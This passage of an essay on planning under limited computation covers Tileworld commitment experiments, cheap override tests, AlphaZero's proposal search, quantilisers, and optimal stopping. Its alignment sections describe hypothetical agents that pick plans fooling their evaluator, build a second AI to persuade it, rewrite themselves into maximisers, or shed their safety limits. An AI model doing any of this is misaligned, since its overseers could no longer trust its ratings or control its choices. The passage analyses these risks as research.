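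Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, then ran a larger experiment in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and build stockpiles, and earned more for tiles that matched the shape of the hole. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 ticks for each combination. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate of change. The difference was not enormous, but it was statistically significant at all rates except the slowest and the fastest.

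The advantage of commitment first grew and then shrank as the world sped up. Pollack explains that in a slow world few new options arise, and the agent has time to think about them anyway. As change speeds up, the agent gains more by ignoring options but also loses more when it ignores a good one, because it can complete fewer tasks. In the fastest world both agents failed at nearly everything.

In fast-changing worlds, constant reconsideration did best in Kinny and Georgeff's experiment but brought no measurable benefit in Pollack's. One possible reason is that Pollack's filter let the agent interrupt its plan for an important enough option, while Kinny and Georgeff's most committed agent didn't stop for anything. If so, what prompts an agent to reconsider matters more than how often it does. Tileworld is deliberately artificial, though, and we can't tell from either experiment how committed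 an agent should be in another setting.

An agent could also adjust how committed it is to a plan as conditions change. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge had an agent compare the estimated value of reconsidering its plan with the value of taking the next step in it. They report that this agent outperformed agents with fixed policies in Tileworld. Their method assumes that the agent knows the statistics of how its world changes and that these statistics stay the same.

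### A cheap test for reopening a decision

Cariani looks for an override that would work outside Tileworld and still take almost no computation. Comparing scores is too specific. Suppose an agent needs two more points to reach its target and is walking towards a distant hole worth five when a hole worth two appears beside it. The agent should choose the nearer hole, but a rule that reacts only to higher scores would ignore it.

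The agent could compare how desirable the two options are overall, which would cover this case. But overall desirability is what deliberation works out, so the override would cost about as much as the thinking it was supposed to save. Cariani proposes that the agent compare individual features instead, and only those it can assess at almost no cost. An incompatible option $o$ triggers the override if, for at least one such feature $i$,

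$$d_i(o) - d_i(c) > \tau_i$$

Here $c$ is the option the agent has already chosen for the same question, $d_i$ measures how good an option is on feature $i$, and $\tau_i$ is the threshold for that feature. In Tileworld the features could include the score, the closeness of the hole, and whether filling it would complete the target. The hole worth two points would then trigger the override by being close or by completing the target.

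The proposal's main advantage is that the override requires less computation than deliberation. However, it can miss an option that is much better overall if the option is only slightly better on each feature and so passes no single threshold. It will also trigger deliberation unnecessarily when an option is excellent on one feature and terrible on the rest. Cariani offers the account as an outline and has not compared it with other rules in simulations.

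A large apparent advantage on one feature is also a likely sign of error. If a new route appears to save the courier half an hour, it may well include the drive that her map gets wrong. The override will make her consider such routes more often than ordinary ones. This does no harm if she checks the drive against another source, but if she deliberates with the map alone, the error that made her reconsider will also determine her decision.

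### Solving an easier problem first

An agent that has not yet made any commitments can still narrow its search by ignoring most of the requirements at first, which computer scientists call relaxing the problem. In the debate on AI alignment, one researcher has argued that people mostly plan this way, rather than by inventing complete plans and rejecting the bad ones.

One example is planning a trip to the grocery shop. The planner needs enough time, a shop near where she will be, fuel in the car, and a way to get frozen food home before it melts. If she is busy, she starts with time, because that requirement rules out the most plans, and finds a free slot in her calendar. Next she picks the shop closest to where she will be just before or after that slot. She then handles each remaining requirement as a small, separate problem. She never compares complete trips, and she leaves details such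 as the exact route until later.

Dividing a problem into subgoals can greatly reduce the number of options an agent has to compare. Suppose the courier's 20 stops lie in four neighbourhoods with five stops each. She first chooses the order of the neighbourhoods by the distances between their centres, with 24 possible orders. She then plans each neighbourhood separately, starting from wherever the last one left her, with 120 possible orders in each. She compares 504 short sequences instead of 2.4 × 10¹⁸ routes. However, she will miss any route that passes through a neighbourhood twice, such as one where she drops off a parcel on the way past and returns later to deliver the others.

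A relaxed problem can also guide a search without ruling out the best plan. If you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path is a straight line. The real path can't be shorter, so the straight-line distance is a lower limit on the distance remaining. The A* search method uses this limit to decide which partial path to extend next. It finds the shortest path as long as the estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance. The courier's branch-and-bound calculation also relaxed the problem, by using the shortest drive to each stop and ignoring whether the drives joined up.

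Relaxation becomes lossy when the agent settles part of its plan by solving the easier problem and doesn't revisit that part. The shopper who chooses Thursday evening may discover that the shop closes at six. She loses only a little time if she goes back and picks another slot, but if she has already arranged the rest of her week around Thursday, she may settle for a worse shop.

Relaxing a problem also biases the agent's estimates. Removing a requirement can make the best solution look better but never worse, and the effect is larger for some options than for others. If the courier ignores one-way streets when she chooses where to start, she will lean towards the district with the most of them, because her estimates there are furthest below the truth. This is a form of the selection for errors described earlier, and it can happen even with a perfect map.

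### Learned proposals

An agent that faces many similar problems can learn which plans are worth considering. In chess, for example, a typical position allows about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead means examining about 1.8 billion sequences. A player who considers only three moves at each step examines 729, but the quality of their play then depends largely on which three they consider.

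AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned to propose moves in chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. For any position $s$, its neural network assigns a probability $P(s,a)$ to each legal move $a$ and estimates who will win. The probabilities are the program's proposal distribution, and the estimate is its evaluator.

The program uses both in a tree search. It starts at the current position and follows a line of play until it reaches a position that it has not yet examined. The network evaluates this new position, and the program uses the result to update its average for every move along the line. It then returns to the start and follows another line. At each position along the way, it selects the move

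$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\left[\,Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}\,\right]$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average result of the lines that went through move $a$ from position $s$, $N(s,a)$ is the number of those lines, and $N(s)$ is the total for all moves from $s$. The factor $c$ sets how much weight the proposals get. In AlphaZero it grows slowly during the search, but treating it as a constant makes the formula easier to follow.

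Early in the search, the second term dominates and the program tries the moves that its network recommends. Each visit to a move increases $N(s,a)$ and so reduces its bonus. The program keeps returning to a move whose average result stays high, but soon stops favouring a recommended move that produces bad results. In a serious game, the program normally plays the move it has visited most.

The formula never excludes a move permanently, because the bonus of an untried move keeps growing with $N(s)$, but the first trial can come very late. Suppose results run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, $c$ is 1, and untried moves start with an average of 0. The network gives a probability of 99% to a favourite whose results average 0.5, and 1% to a single alternative. The program will first try the alternative after about 2,700 lines of play. If the network gives the alternative 0.1% instead, the first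 trial comes after about 250,000 lines, almost a hundred times as many. A program with a limited budget will therefore never try a move whose probability is low enough.

AlphaZero examined about 800 lines per move during training, too few to try either alternative in this example. Its designers partly solved this problem by adding random noise to the proposals at the start of each training search, so that the program sometimes tried moves its network rated poorly. After each search, training adjusted the network so that its proposals came closer to the moves the search had visited most. If a poorly rated move turned out well, the network became more likely to propose it in later games. AlphaZero won matches against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second.

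### Must the filter already know the answer?

The obvious objection to all the lossy methods is that the agent's filter may discard the good plans unless the agent already knows where they are, in which case it has no need to search.

Bratman and colleagues, and later Cariani, accept part of this point about the override. If an override reopened a decision only when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent could skip the deliberation and adopt the new option. A perfect filter would make the rest of the agent's thinking redundant, so a useful filter has to take less computation than the thinking it saves and be less accurate.

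A filter can help even if it is far from perfect. Suppose an agent has 1,000 plans whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It has time to assess only ten of them carefully, and assume for simplicity that its careful assessments are always right. It first applies a quick test to all 1,000 plans, then carefully assesses the ten that score highest.

| Correlation between the quick test and true value | Average value of the plan chosen |
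|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 0 (ten plans at random) | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.0 |

Assessing all 1,000 plans carefully would yield 3.2 on average. A test with a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in value, but it gives the agent about two thirds of what a full search would gain over picking a plan at random. Weak information can therefore be very useful when applied to many plans, and the objection is wrong that the agent either knows where the good plans are or doesn't.

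The last row shows that part of the objection still holds, because a misleading filter is worse than none. An agent needs information from outside the quick test to tell whether the test's correlation with true value is positive or negative. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved a "no free lunch" theorem for search. They showed that all methods of choosing which plans to examine do equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning values to a finite set of plans, as long as they don't examine the same plan twice. A filter can help only because real problems are not a random sample of all conceivable ones.

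Each of the lossy methods requires some knowledge in advance, but the agent can acquire it once and use it many times. An agent that sticks to its plans reuses the deliberation that went into them. Relaxation relies on facts about the agent's surroundings that hold for many goals. Someone short of time, for example, can start with her calendar whether she is planning a meeting, a holiday or a workout, though this would help less if her calendar were empty. AlphaZero needed millions of training games to learn which moves to propose, but the training was worthwhile because it could use what it learned in every later game. These methods can fail when circumstances change, because an old filter may discard the plans that have become good.

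A filter can also protect the agent from its evaluator's errors if the filter uses information that is independent of the evaluator. If the courier considers only routes made up of drives she has done herself, she will leave out the drive that the map wrongly lists as taking one minute, either because she has never tried it or because she remembers that it took thirty. If she instead uses software that learned to propose routes by practising on the same map, it will have learned that the mistaken drive saves a lot of time, and will suggest it first. She would then be just as likely to choose the wrong route as if she had searched exhaustively, even though she would consider far fewer routes.

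## Does it help to avoid taking the top-rated plan?

An agent could consider a wide range of plans but select less hard among them, instead of narrowing the range. For example, it could accept any plan it rates as good enough. The highest-rated plans are the most likely to be overrated, so accepting a slightly lower-rated plan might avoid much of the risk.

### Accepting any plan above a threshold

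Suppose the agent picks at random among all plans rated above a threshold. In the earlier example, true values and errors both had a standard deviation of 1, and one plan in 10,000 got the top rating but lost 100 units of value. With a threshold of 3, about one in 170 of the acceptable plans is disastrous. That share rises to one in three with a threshold of 5 and nine in ten with a threshold of 6. A high threshold gives little protection here because raising it excludes good plans but none of the disastrous ones.

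A threshold also gives the agent no reason to prefer a modest plan to an extreme one. In one example from the debate on AI alignment, an agent needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes a single paperclip. It would also meet the threshold by turning the universe into cream cheese and then pressing the button.

Armstrong (2011) pointed out in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that an agent able to rewrite itself could meet its target by becoming a maximiser, which might be easier than working out a complicated strategy. A reader illustrated this with Sally, a satisficer who needs an expected 9 paperclips and is about to enter a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and then 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she turned herself into a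 maximiser, she would hold out for 10, raising her expectation to 9.

Sally has this problem only because she applies her threshold to one move at a time. If she chose a complete policy before the toss, she could decide to refuse the first offer without rewriting herself. Other readers objected that an agent already above its target has no reason to change. These are good objections to the claim that satisficers *want* to become maximisers, but they don't give a satisficer any reason to avoid becoming one.

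This indifference would matter little if extreme plans were a tiny share of the acceptable ones, but the two researchers behind the evaluation-child parable suspect that extreme plans could be the majority. Suppose a plan consists of 100 actions with ten options for each. If succeeding honestly requires 40 specific actions, the other 60 are free, so 10⁶⁰ plans succeed honestly. If fooling the evaluator requires only 30 specific actions, 10⁷⁰ plans do that, and a plan chosen at random from the acceptable ones will almost certainly fool the evaluator. The researchers worried in particular about short plans that create a second, dangerous AI to persuade the evaluator.

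Nobody has shown that tricks are generally shorter than honest successes. The argument also relies on treating every sequence of actions as equally likely, but an agent can give more weight to ordinary plans.

### Quantilisers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that does so, which she called a quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and an expected-utility maximiser. It needs a fraction $q$ and a base distribution $\gamma$, which might give each plan the probability that a person would carry it out. The quantiliser sorts the plans by rating and goes down the list until the plans it has passed have a total probability of $q$ under $\gamma$. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to $\gamma$:

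$$Q(\pi) = \begin{cases} \gamma(\pi)/q & \text{if } \pi \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A plan that straddles the boundary gets the remaining probability. When $q = 1$, the agent samples from the base distribution $\gamma$. As $q$ approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser over the plans that have nonzero probability under $\gamma$.

Let $c(\pi) \ge 0$ be the harm that a plan does, which the evaluator may miss completely. Since no plan is more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $\gamma$,

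$$E_Q[c] = \sum_{\pi} Q(\pi)\,c(\pi) \;\le\; \sum_{\pi} \frac{\gamma(\pi)}{q}\,c(\pi) = \frac{1}{q}\,E_\gamma[c]$$

With $q = 0.01$, expected harm is at most 100 times what it would be under the base distribution. The agent doesn't have to know which plans are harmful, as long as plans drawn from the base distribution do little harm on average.

Taylor also showed that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher average rating. If a rule made any plan more than $1/q$ times as likely, the guarantee would fail in the case where that plan does all the harm. So every rule with the guarantee is subject to the same cap, and giving the top-rated plans as much probability as the cap allows produces the highest average rating.

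In the example with disastrous plans, the expected harm from disasters under the base distribution is 100/10,000, or 0.01. A quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ can raise this to at most 1. It reaches that limit here because every disaster has a top rating and so falls in the top 1% of plans, where one plan in 100 is a disaster. The other plans in the top 1% are worth 1.89 on average, and the quantiliser's choice is worth 0.87 on average once disasters are included. A maximiser searching the same plans would always choose a disaster.

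### Taking the best of a small sample

A quantiliser can draw $m$ plans from the base distribution, rate them, and pick one at random from the top $k$, instead of listing the whole plan space. The expected harm of its choice is at most the total harm of all $m$ plans divided by $k$. On average, that total is $m$ times the expected harm of a single plan drawn from the base distribution, so choosing this way multiplies expected harm by at most $m/k$. An agent that draws 10,000 plans and picks at random from the top 100 therefore has the same guarantee as a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$.

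An agent that draws 100 plans and takes the best one also has this guarantee, since $m$ is 100 and $k$ is 1, and it rates only a hundredth as many plans. In general, taking the best of $n$ plans multiplies expected harm by at most $n$. A small sample from a trustworthy generator is therefore already a form of soft selection, even though the agent takes the highest-rated plan it has seen. A comment on *explained simply quantilizers* recommends this method as simpler than quantilising and almost as good. The figures for the running example support this:

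| Largest possible increase in harm | Value of the quantiliser's choice | Value of the best of n plans |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.14 | 0.99 |
| 30 times | 1.27 | 1.14 |
| 100 times | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 times | −7.8 | −7.4 |

The quantiliser does slightly better in the first three rows because it raises the probability of all its top plans by the full amount allowed. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the exact factor for best-of-n selection as $nF^{\,n-1}$, where $F$ is the share of base plans rated no higher than the given plan. With $n = 100$, the factor is close to 100 for the highest-rated plans but only 37 for a plan at the edge of the top 1%.

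Developers of language models often use a different limit. They penalise a model for its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far its choices have moved, on average, from the original model's. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) puts the upper limit for the best of 100 plans at about 3.6. But a limit on the average doesn't cap the probability of any single plan. In the running example, an agent with a divergence of 3.6 could choose a disaster 47% of the time, whereas the best of 100 plans is a disaster only 1% of the time. *MONA* (2025), a paper on preventing AI systems from exploiting flawed rewards, makes the related objection that this divergence is not directly connected to how dangerous an action is.

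### Setting the limit from the evaluator's reliability

The best $q$ in the running example is about 1/30, but an agent would need to know how common and how harmful disasters are to work this out. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which applied quantilising to agents with faulty rewards, left open the question of when an agent could set its own threshold.

One approach uses an estimate of how much the evaluator overrates ordinary plans. Let $k$ now be the average overrating under the base distribution, counting plans that the evaluator underrates as zero. Overrating is a kind of harm, so the same guarantee applies to it:

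$$E_Q[V] \;\ge\; E_Q[r] - \frac{k}{q}$$

Here $r$ is a plan's rating and $V$ its true value. A smaller $q$ raises the average rating but also increases the possible error, and the agent picks the $q$ that makes the right-hand side largest. If even this largest value is below the value of doing nothing, the agent does nothing.

In the running example $k$ is about 0.41, and the agent would set $q$ at about 0.4. Its choice would be worth 0.66, roughly half of what it could get with the best $q$. The method is so cautious because it allows for all the overrating being concentrated in the top plans, whereas most of the overrating in this example is ordinary noise.

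In 2023 an alignment researcher proposed a more refined version. The agent has a probability distribution over possible utility functions, which it might learn from examples people have rated. It also has a generalisation bound, a guarantee about how well this distribution fits the true utility of ordinary plans. Developers can get this bound by testing on examples kept out of training. The agent then considers every utility function that could be the true one, given the bound, and chooses plans to do as well as possible in the worst case.

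In the researcher's toy examples, $q$ ranged from 0.63 down to 0.02, and the agent selected more strictly when it had better information. The resulting agent is often a quantiliser, but sometimes it also leaves out the highest-rated plans because their ratings are too uncertain.

Generalisation bounds can be very loose. The researcher cites an upper bound of about 16% on the error of a digit-recognition program whose estimated error was 1.8%. A loose bound makes the agent more cautious than it needs to be. More seriously, the bound covers only plans like those in the tests, and the researcher acknowledges that it offers little help in situations the tests didn't include.

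A follow-up project, *AISC team report* (2023), investigated what an agent must know for soft selection to beat maximising. If the agent's beliefs about the true utility are well calibrated, maximising expected utility is always optimal. This fits Smith and Winkler's remedy of correcting the ratings. Soft selection is for an agent that has some idea how wrong its ratings are on average but can't tell which ones are wrong.

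Where developers can check the true quality of a choice, they can also set the limit by experiment. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* shows that, under certain conditions, true quality has a single peak as selection gets stronger, so the peak is practical to find. In robot experiments, Khattar and colleagues drew one of the 75 candidate movement sequences at random, favouring those with better scores, instead of always taking the top one. This helped only modestly. When the preference for better scores was very weak, the robot lost most of the benefit of having candidates to choose from, and no single setting was best for both safety violations and safe completion under every type of simulator error.

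### Where does the base distribution come from?

*Embedded Agency* raises this question about quantilisers. In the courier's case, one in ten of all possible orders includes the drive that her map gets wrong. If her base distribution makes all orders equally likely, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ could choose such an order every time without exceeding its limit. If the base distribution consists of experienced drivers' routes, and only one in 10,000 of those includes the drive, the quantiliser will choose one at most 1% of the time.

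A uniform base distribution is no safer for more powerful agents. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that many decision rules, including quantilisers with a uniform base distribution, tend to favour power-seeking across a wide range of goals.

An alternative is to learn the distribution from human behaviour, as language models do when they learn to predict text. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, suggests building a quantiliser by sampling from such a model under suitable conditions, but doubts that quantilising makes these models much more useful for alignment. A critic replied that the point is to be safer than systems that don't imitate people at all. However, the guarantee applies to the model's distribution, which may differ from real people's. If people do something disastrous one time in a million and the model does it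 one time in 10,000, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ could do it 1% of the time.

Human behaviour can also be a poor starting point if ordinary actions have large effects, both good and bad. Suppose half of all ordinary plans do 50 units of harm and the other half do 50 units of good. The average effect is zero, but the expected harm, ignoring the good, is 25. With $q = 0.01$, the guarantee only limits expected harm to 2,500, so the quantiliser could choose a harmful plan every time without breaking it.

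### Repeated choices

Taylor's guarantee covers a single decision. If an agent quantilises several decisions separately, each one can multiply the probability of a sequence of choices by $1/q$. With $q = 0.01$, three decisions can make a sequence a million times as likely as under the base distribution. This is dangerous when harm depends on a combination of choices. If the harms of separate decisions simply add up, the expected total is still at most $1/q$ times the base total.

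In one thought experiment, an AI buys or sells a single share every minute, and the base distribution is a coin toss. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. The AI could write a dangerous program this way, even though no single trade would be more than twice as likely as under the coin toss.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) extends quantilising to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that costs are independent in a way that excludes the share-trading case. An agent can keep the original guarantee by applying one $q$ to its whole policy, but it can then be only slightly selective at each step. If it spreads $q = 0.01$ evenly over 100 decisions, it can exclude only about the worst 5% of its options each time.

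### Useful plans are rare too

The cap on probabilities applies to good plans as much as to harmful ones. If people would come up with a certain brilliant plan once in a million attempts, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ will choose it at most once in 10,000 attempts. So it can't reliably do something that almost nobody would think of, though it can do a good version of what people already do.

*Embedded Agency* cautions that if the designers lower $q$, performance will seem to improve while the risk rises, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. In the running example, reducing $q$ from 1/30 to 1/1,000 raises the average value of the non-disastrous choices from 1.58 to 2.40, but one choice in ten then loses 100 units.

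### Would the agent keep its limit?

*Embedded Agency* also objects that a quantiliser has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds other agents. MIRI's partial answer is that building a maximiser may be a good way to reach a threshold, but a quantiliser will rarely do it if it is very unlikely under the base distribution. If a person would hand a decision to a maximiser once in a million times, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ would do so at most once in 10,000.

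This answer depends on delegation being rare in the base distribution, which it wouldn't be if the agent imitated engineers who write optimisation software every day. The risk also accumulates over many decisions, even if the agent is unlikely to give up its limit in any one of them. If the chance is one in 10,000 each time, there is a 63% chance that it does so at least once in 10,000 independent decisions.

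## When should an agent stop looking and act?

An agent that takes the best of *n* plans has to choose *n*. It could fix *n* in advance, but it can also use what it learns from each plan to decide whether to examine another. How well it can decide when to stop depends on what it knows about the remaining plans and about the time and computation needed to examine them.

### Aspiration levels

Satisficing requires the least knowledge. In Simon's 1955 version, the agent examines options one at a time and accepts the first one that meets a standard, which he called the aspiration level, a term from psychology. In his example, someone selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Simon argued that this can be reasonable even though a rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, because the seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next.

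The aspiration level rises when the agent finds satisfactory options easily and falls when it doesn't. An agent whose initial demands can't be met will lower them until some option meets them. It can also respond to failure by looking for options it had not considered, and Simon called an agent more persistent the more it does this. He admitted that the principle was vague, and he didn't specify how fast the level should rise or fall.

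In an appendix, Simon worked out what the seller should do if she knew the probability of every offer on every future day. She should accept no less today than she can expect to get by refusing today's offers and setting the best prices from then on. She can calculate this by working backwards from the last day. Suppose she must sell within five days and gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000. On the fifth day she has to take the offer she gets, which averages $15,000, so on the fourth day she should accept anything above $15,000. The same reasoning gives minimum prices of $16,250 for the third day, about $16,950 for the second and about $17,420 for the first. Her aspiration level falls because the deadline is approaching, even though she learns nothing new about the market.

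This calculation requires almost complete information about future offers. Simon thought a seller without that information would set a high price at first, watch the offers that came in, and adjust her price without calculating probabilities.

### The best level when the agent knows the odds

Many searches have no last day, but each look costs something. Let $X$ be the value of the next option, $c$ the cost of looking at it, and $y$ the value of the best option so far. One more look gains the agent $X - y$ if the new option is better and nothing if it isn't, so the expected gain is $E[\max(X - y, 0)]$. This gain shrinks as $y$ rises. The reservation value $z$ is the point at which it equals the cost:

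$$c = E[\max(X - z,\, 0)]$$

The agent should look again if its best option so far is worth less than $z$, and stop otherwise. It doesn't have to think more than one look ahead, because its best option never gets worse. Once one more look isn't worthwhile, no later look will be either.

Suppose an option's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each look subtracts 0.02 from the agent's payoff. The expected gain at $z$ is then $(1-z)^2/2$, which equals 0.02 when $z = 0.8$. One option in five exceeds 0.8, so the search takes five looks on average. The chosen option is worth 0.9 on average and the looks subtract 0.1, which leaves 0.8, the reservation value. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, points out that the reservation value is also what an agent can expect from the best possible search through an endless supply of such options.

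| Aspiration level | Average number of looks | Average value of the option taken | Value after search costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | −1.0 |

Satisficing at a level of 0.8 is the optimal policy here. An agent that fixes the number of looks in advance can get at most 0.74, by taking the best of six. The level doesn't have to be exactly right, but an agent loses far more by insisting on near-perfection than by settling too easily.

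An aspiration level also limits how strongly the agent selects. If it takes the first acceptable plan, its chance of choosing any particular plan is at most the average number of looks times the chance of that plan coming up in a single look. With five looks on average, the cap is the same as for a quantiliser with $q = 0.2$. So even an agent that stops only to save time gets some protection against plans that its evaluator overrates. The protection weakens as computation gets cheaper. If the cost per look in this example fell by a factor of 100, the agent would examine 50 options on average instead of five.

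### When the agent is wrong about the odds

An agent with a fixed acceptance threshold can do very badly if it misjudges what options are available. If the options are worth between 0 and 0.7, an agent that holds out for 0.8 will search forever.

Simon's adjustable level avoids this. Suppose an agent demands 0.95 at the first look and lowers its demand by 0.05 after each option it rejects. If values run from 0 to 1, it ends up with 0.76 on average after search costs, slightly less than the optimal 0.80. If they run from 0 to 0.7, no option can meet its first six demands, and it ends up with 0.38, compared with 0.53 under the best rule for that range. The adjustable level suits an agent that is unsure of the range, but how well it performs depends on where it starts and how fast it falls.

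An agent that learns about the range of offers as it searches may need to accept one offer but refuse a better one, which no single aspiration level allows. For example, suppose a shopper doesn't know which of two streets she is on. On one, every shop's offer is worth 0.4, and on the other, half the offers are worth 0.5 and half 0.9. She should accept an offer of 0.4, since the rest on that street are the same, but refuse an offer of 0.5, because a 0.9 is probably nearby.

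Errors in the evaluator can also make an agent search too long. In the earlier model, true values and rating errors both had a standard deviation of 1. Suppose each look subtracts 0.05 from the agent's final value. An agent that takes its ratings at face value thinks plans differ more than they do, so it overestimates the gain from further search. It searches until it finds a plan rated above 2.0, which takes about 13 plans on average. If it corrected its ratings for error, it would accept any plan rated above 1.5 and examine about seven. The longer search finds slightly better plans, but after the deductions for looking, the agent ends up with 0.68 instead of 0.77.

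The world can also change while the agent is searching, but an agent that knows the risk can allow for it. Suppose each look carries a 5% chance that the whole opportunity disappears. Weitzman's version of the formula covers such cases, and in the example with values from 0 to 1 it lowers the best level to stop at from 0.8 to 0.67. An agent that ignores the risk and holds out for 0.8 gets 0.63 on average instead of 0.67. The loss is small here, but it would be larger if the unexpected risk were larger.

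### Which option to examine first

Unlike in the cases so far, an agent in practice usually knows something about its options before examining them, for example that one idea is safe and another is a long shot. Weitzman imagined Pandora facing several closed boxes, each with its own opening cost and known distribution of prizes. She can open them in any order and stop whenever she likes, but she keeps only the best prize she finds.

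Weitzman proved that she should work out a reservation value for each box, using the same formula as before, and always open the closed box with the highest one. She should stop when her best prize exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed.

| | Box A | Box B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of opening | 15 | 20 |
| Prize | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 one time in five, otherwise nothing |
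| Average prize | 77.5 | 48 |
| Equation for $z$ | $15 = \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - z)$ | $20 = \tfrac{1}{5}(240 - z)$ |
| Reservation value | 70 | 140 |

Pandora should open box B first, even though box A is cheaper to open, has a higher average prize and never pays less than 55. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains why for a similar pair of boxes. If she starts with A, she should open B whatever A contains, so she always pays for both. If she starts with B and finds 240, she can stop and save the 15 that A would have cost. This happens one time in five, so it saves her 3 on average. Her final prize is the same in either order, so on average she ends up with 78 if she starts with B and 75 if she starts with A.

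In Weitzman's original example, the boxes are two technologies that a research department could develop. The safe technology takes one period to develop and the risky one takes two, and money earns 10% interest per period. Starting with the risky technology is still better, but only slightly, with an expected present value of 56.3 compared with 55.9 for starting with the safe one.

Long shots do well under this rule because Pandora can ignore a bad prize. A box's reservation value depends on the chance of a prize good enough to end the search, and outcomes below that value don't affect it, however bad they are. If every box contains the same prize $R$ with probability $p$ and is otherwise empty, the reservation value is $R - c/p$. Pandora should then start with the box that offers the highest chance of success per unit of cost, which is also the best way to look for a lost object.

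The rule saves a lot of computation. Without it, Pandora would have to consider every possible set of closed boxes together with every possible value of the best prize found so far. With 20 boxes, there are more than a million such sets. With the rule, she needs only 20 calculations, one per box, because each reservation value depends only on its own box.

But Weitzman warns that the rule depends on its assumptions more than one might expect. A deadline can reverse the order in which Pandora should open the boxes. If she has time to open only one, she should choose A, which yields 62.5 on average after costs, compared with 28 for B. The rule also assumes that the contents of one box give no information about the others. When they do, it may be worth opening a box mainly for that information, and Weitzman saw no simple rule for such cases.

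Pandora also must open a box before taking its prize, whereas an agent can often carry out a plan without simulating it first. If she could take a box unopened, her best strategy would be to open B and, if it was empty, take A without opening it. This would be worth 90, because she would never pay to open A.

A faulty evaluator is especially harmful here because the rule favours options with a small chance of looking superb. Suppose box B is really empty half the times Pandora thinks she sees 240 in it. If she trusts what she sees, she will open B first, stop when it seems to contain 240, and end up with 54 on average. She would average 62.5 if she opened A and ignored B. An agent that follows Weitzman's rule should therefore check whether an option's apparent upside comes from the option itself or from uncertainty about how to rate it.

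### Improving one plan over time

An agent can also spend its time improving a single plan. Route-planning software can start with any order of stops and keep rearranging them, so the courier has a usable route whenever she decides to leave. In 1988 the computer scientists Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for methods like this, which can give an answer at any time and tend to give better ones the longer they run. A performance profile is a curve that shows how the answer's quality grows with time. Developers can estimate it by running the algorithm on many earlier problems.

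The agent should stop when the next moment of computation would improve the plan by less than the delay costs. Suppose quality after time $t$ is $1 - e^{-t}$ and the cost of time is $0.1t$. The agent then wants to maximise

$$1 - e^{-t} - 0.1\,t$$

Quality increases at a rate of $e^{-t}$, and the time penalty increases at a rate of 0.1. The agent should stop when these rates are equal, at $t = \ln 10$, or about 2.3. Quality is then 0.90, and the net benefit after subtracting the time penalty is 0.67. If the agent waited until $t = 10$, it would have a nearly perfect plan but no net benefit.

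Problems differ in how quickly thinking helps. With quality $1 - e^{-kt}$ and the same cost of time, the best stopping time is as follows:

| Rate of improvement $k$ | Best stopping time | Quality when the agent stops | Value after the cost of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent should think longer about harder problems, but only up to a point. If thinking helps too slowly, the agent should act at once. The table also applies to faster hardware. With a computer ten times as fast, the agent can do twice as much computation and act in a fifth of the time.

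The calculation works only if the agent knows the profile and if improvements keep getting smaller. Many searches progress less evenly. A route planner might find nothing for a minute and then discover a different arrangement that saves half an hour, which an agent that stops as soon as progress slows would miss. An average profile can also be wrong for the problem at hand, so it helps to monitor how the plan is improving. But the plan's rating is not enough to go on if the evaluator is faulty. In the best-of-n experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy score kept rising after true quality had started to fall. An agent in that position should stop before true quality peaks, but it can't tell from the rating where the peak is.

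### Protos, a program that decided when to stop

Eric Horvitz applied this approach to medicine in his program Protos. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) describes a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, she needs a mechanical ventilator immediately, or her heart may stop. If she isn't, a ventilator could lead to a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. She should have the ventilator only if the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold.

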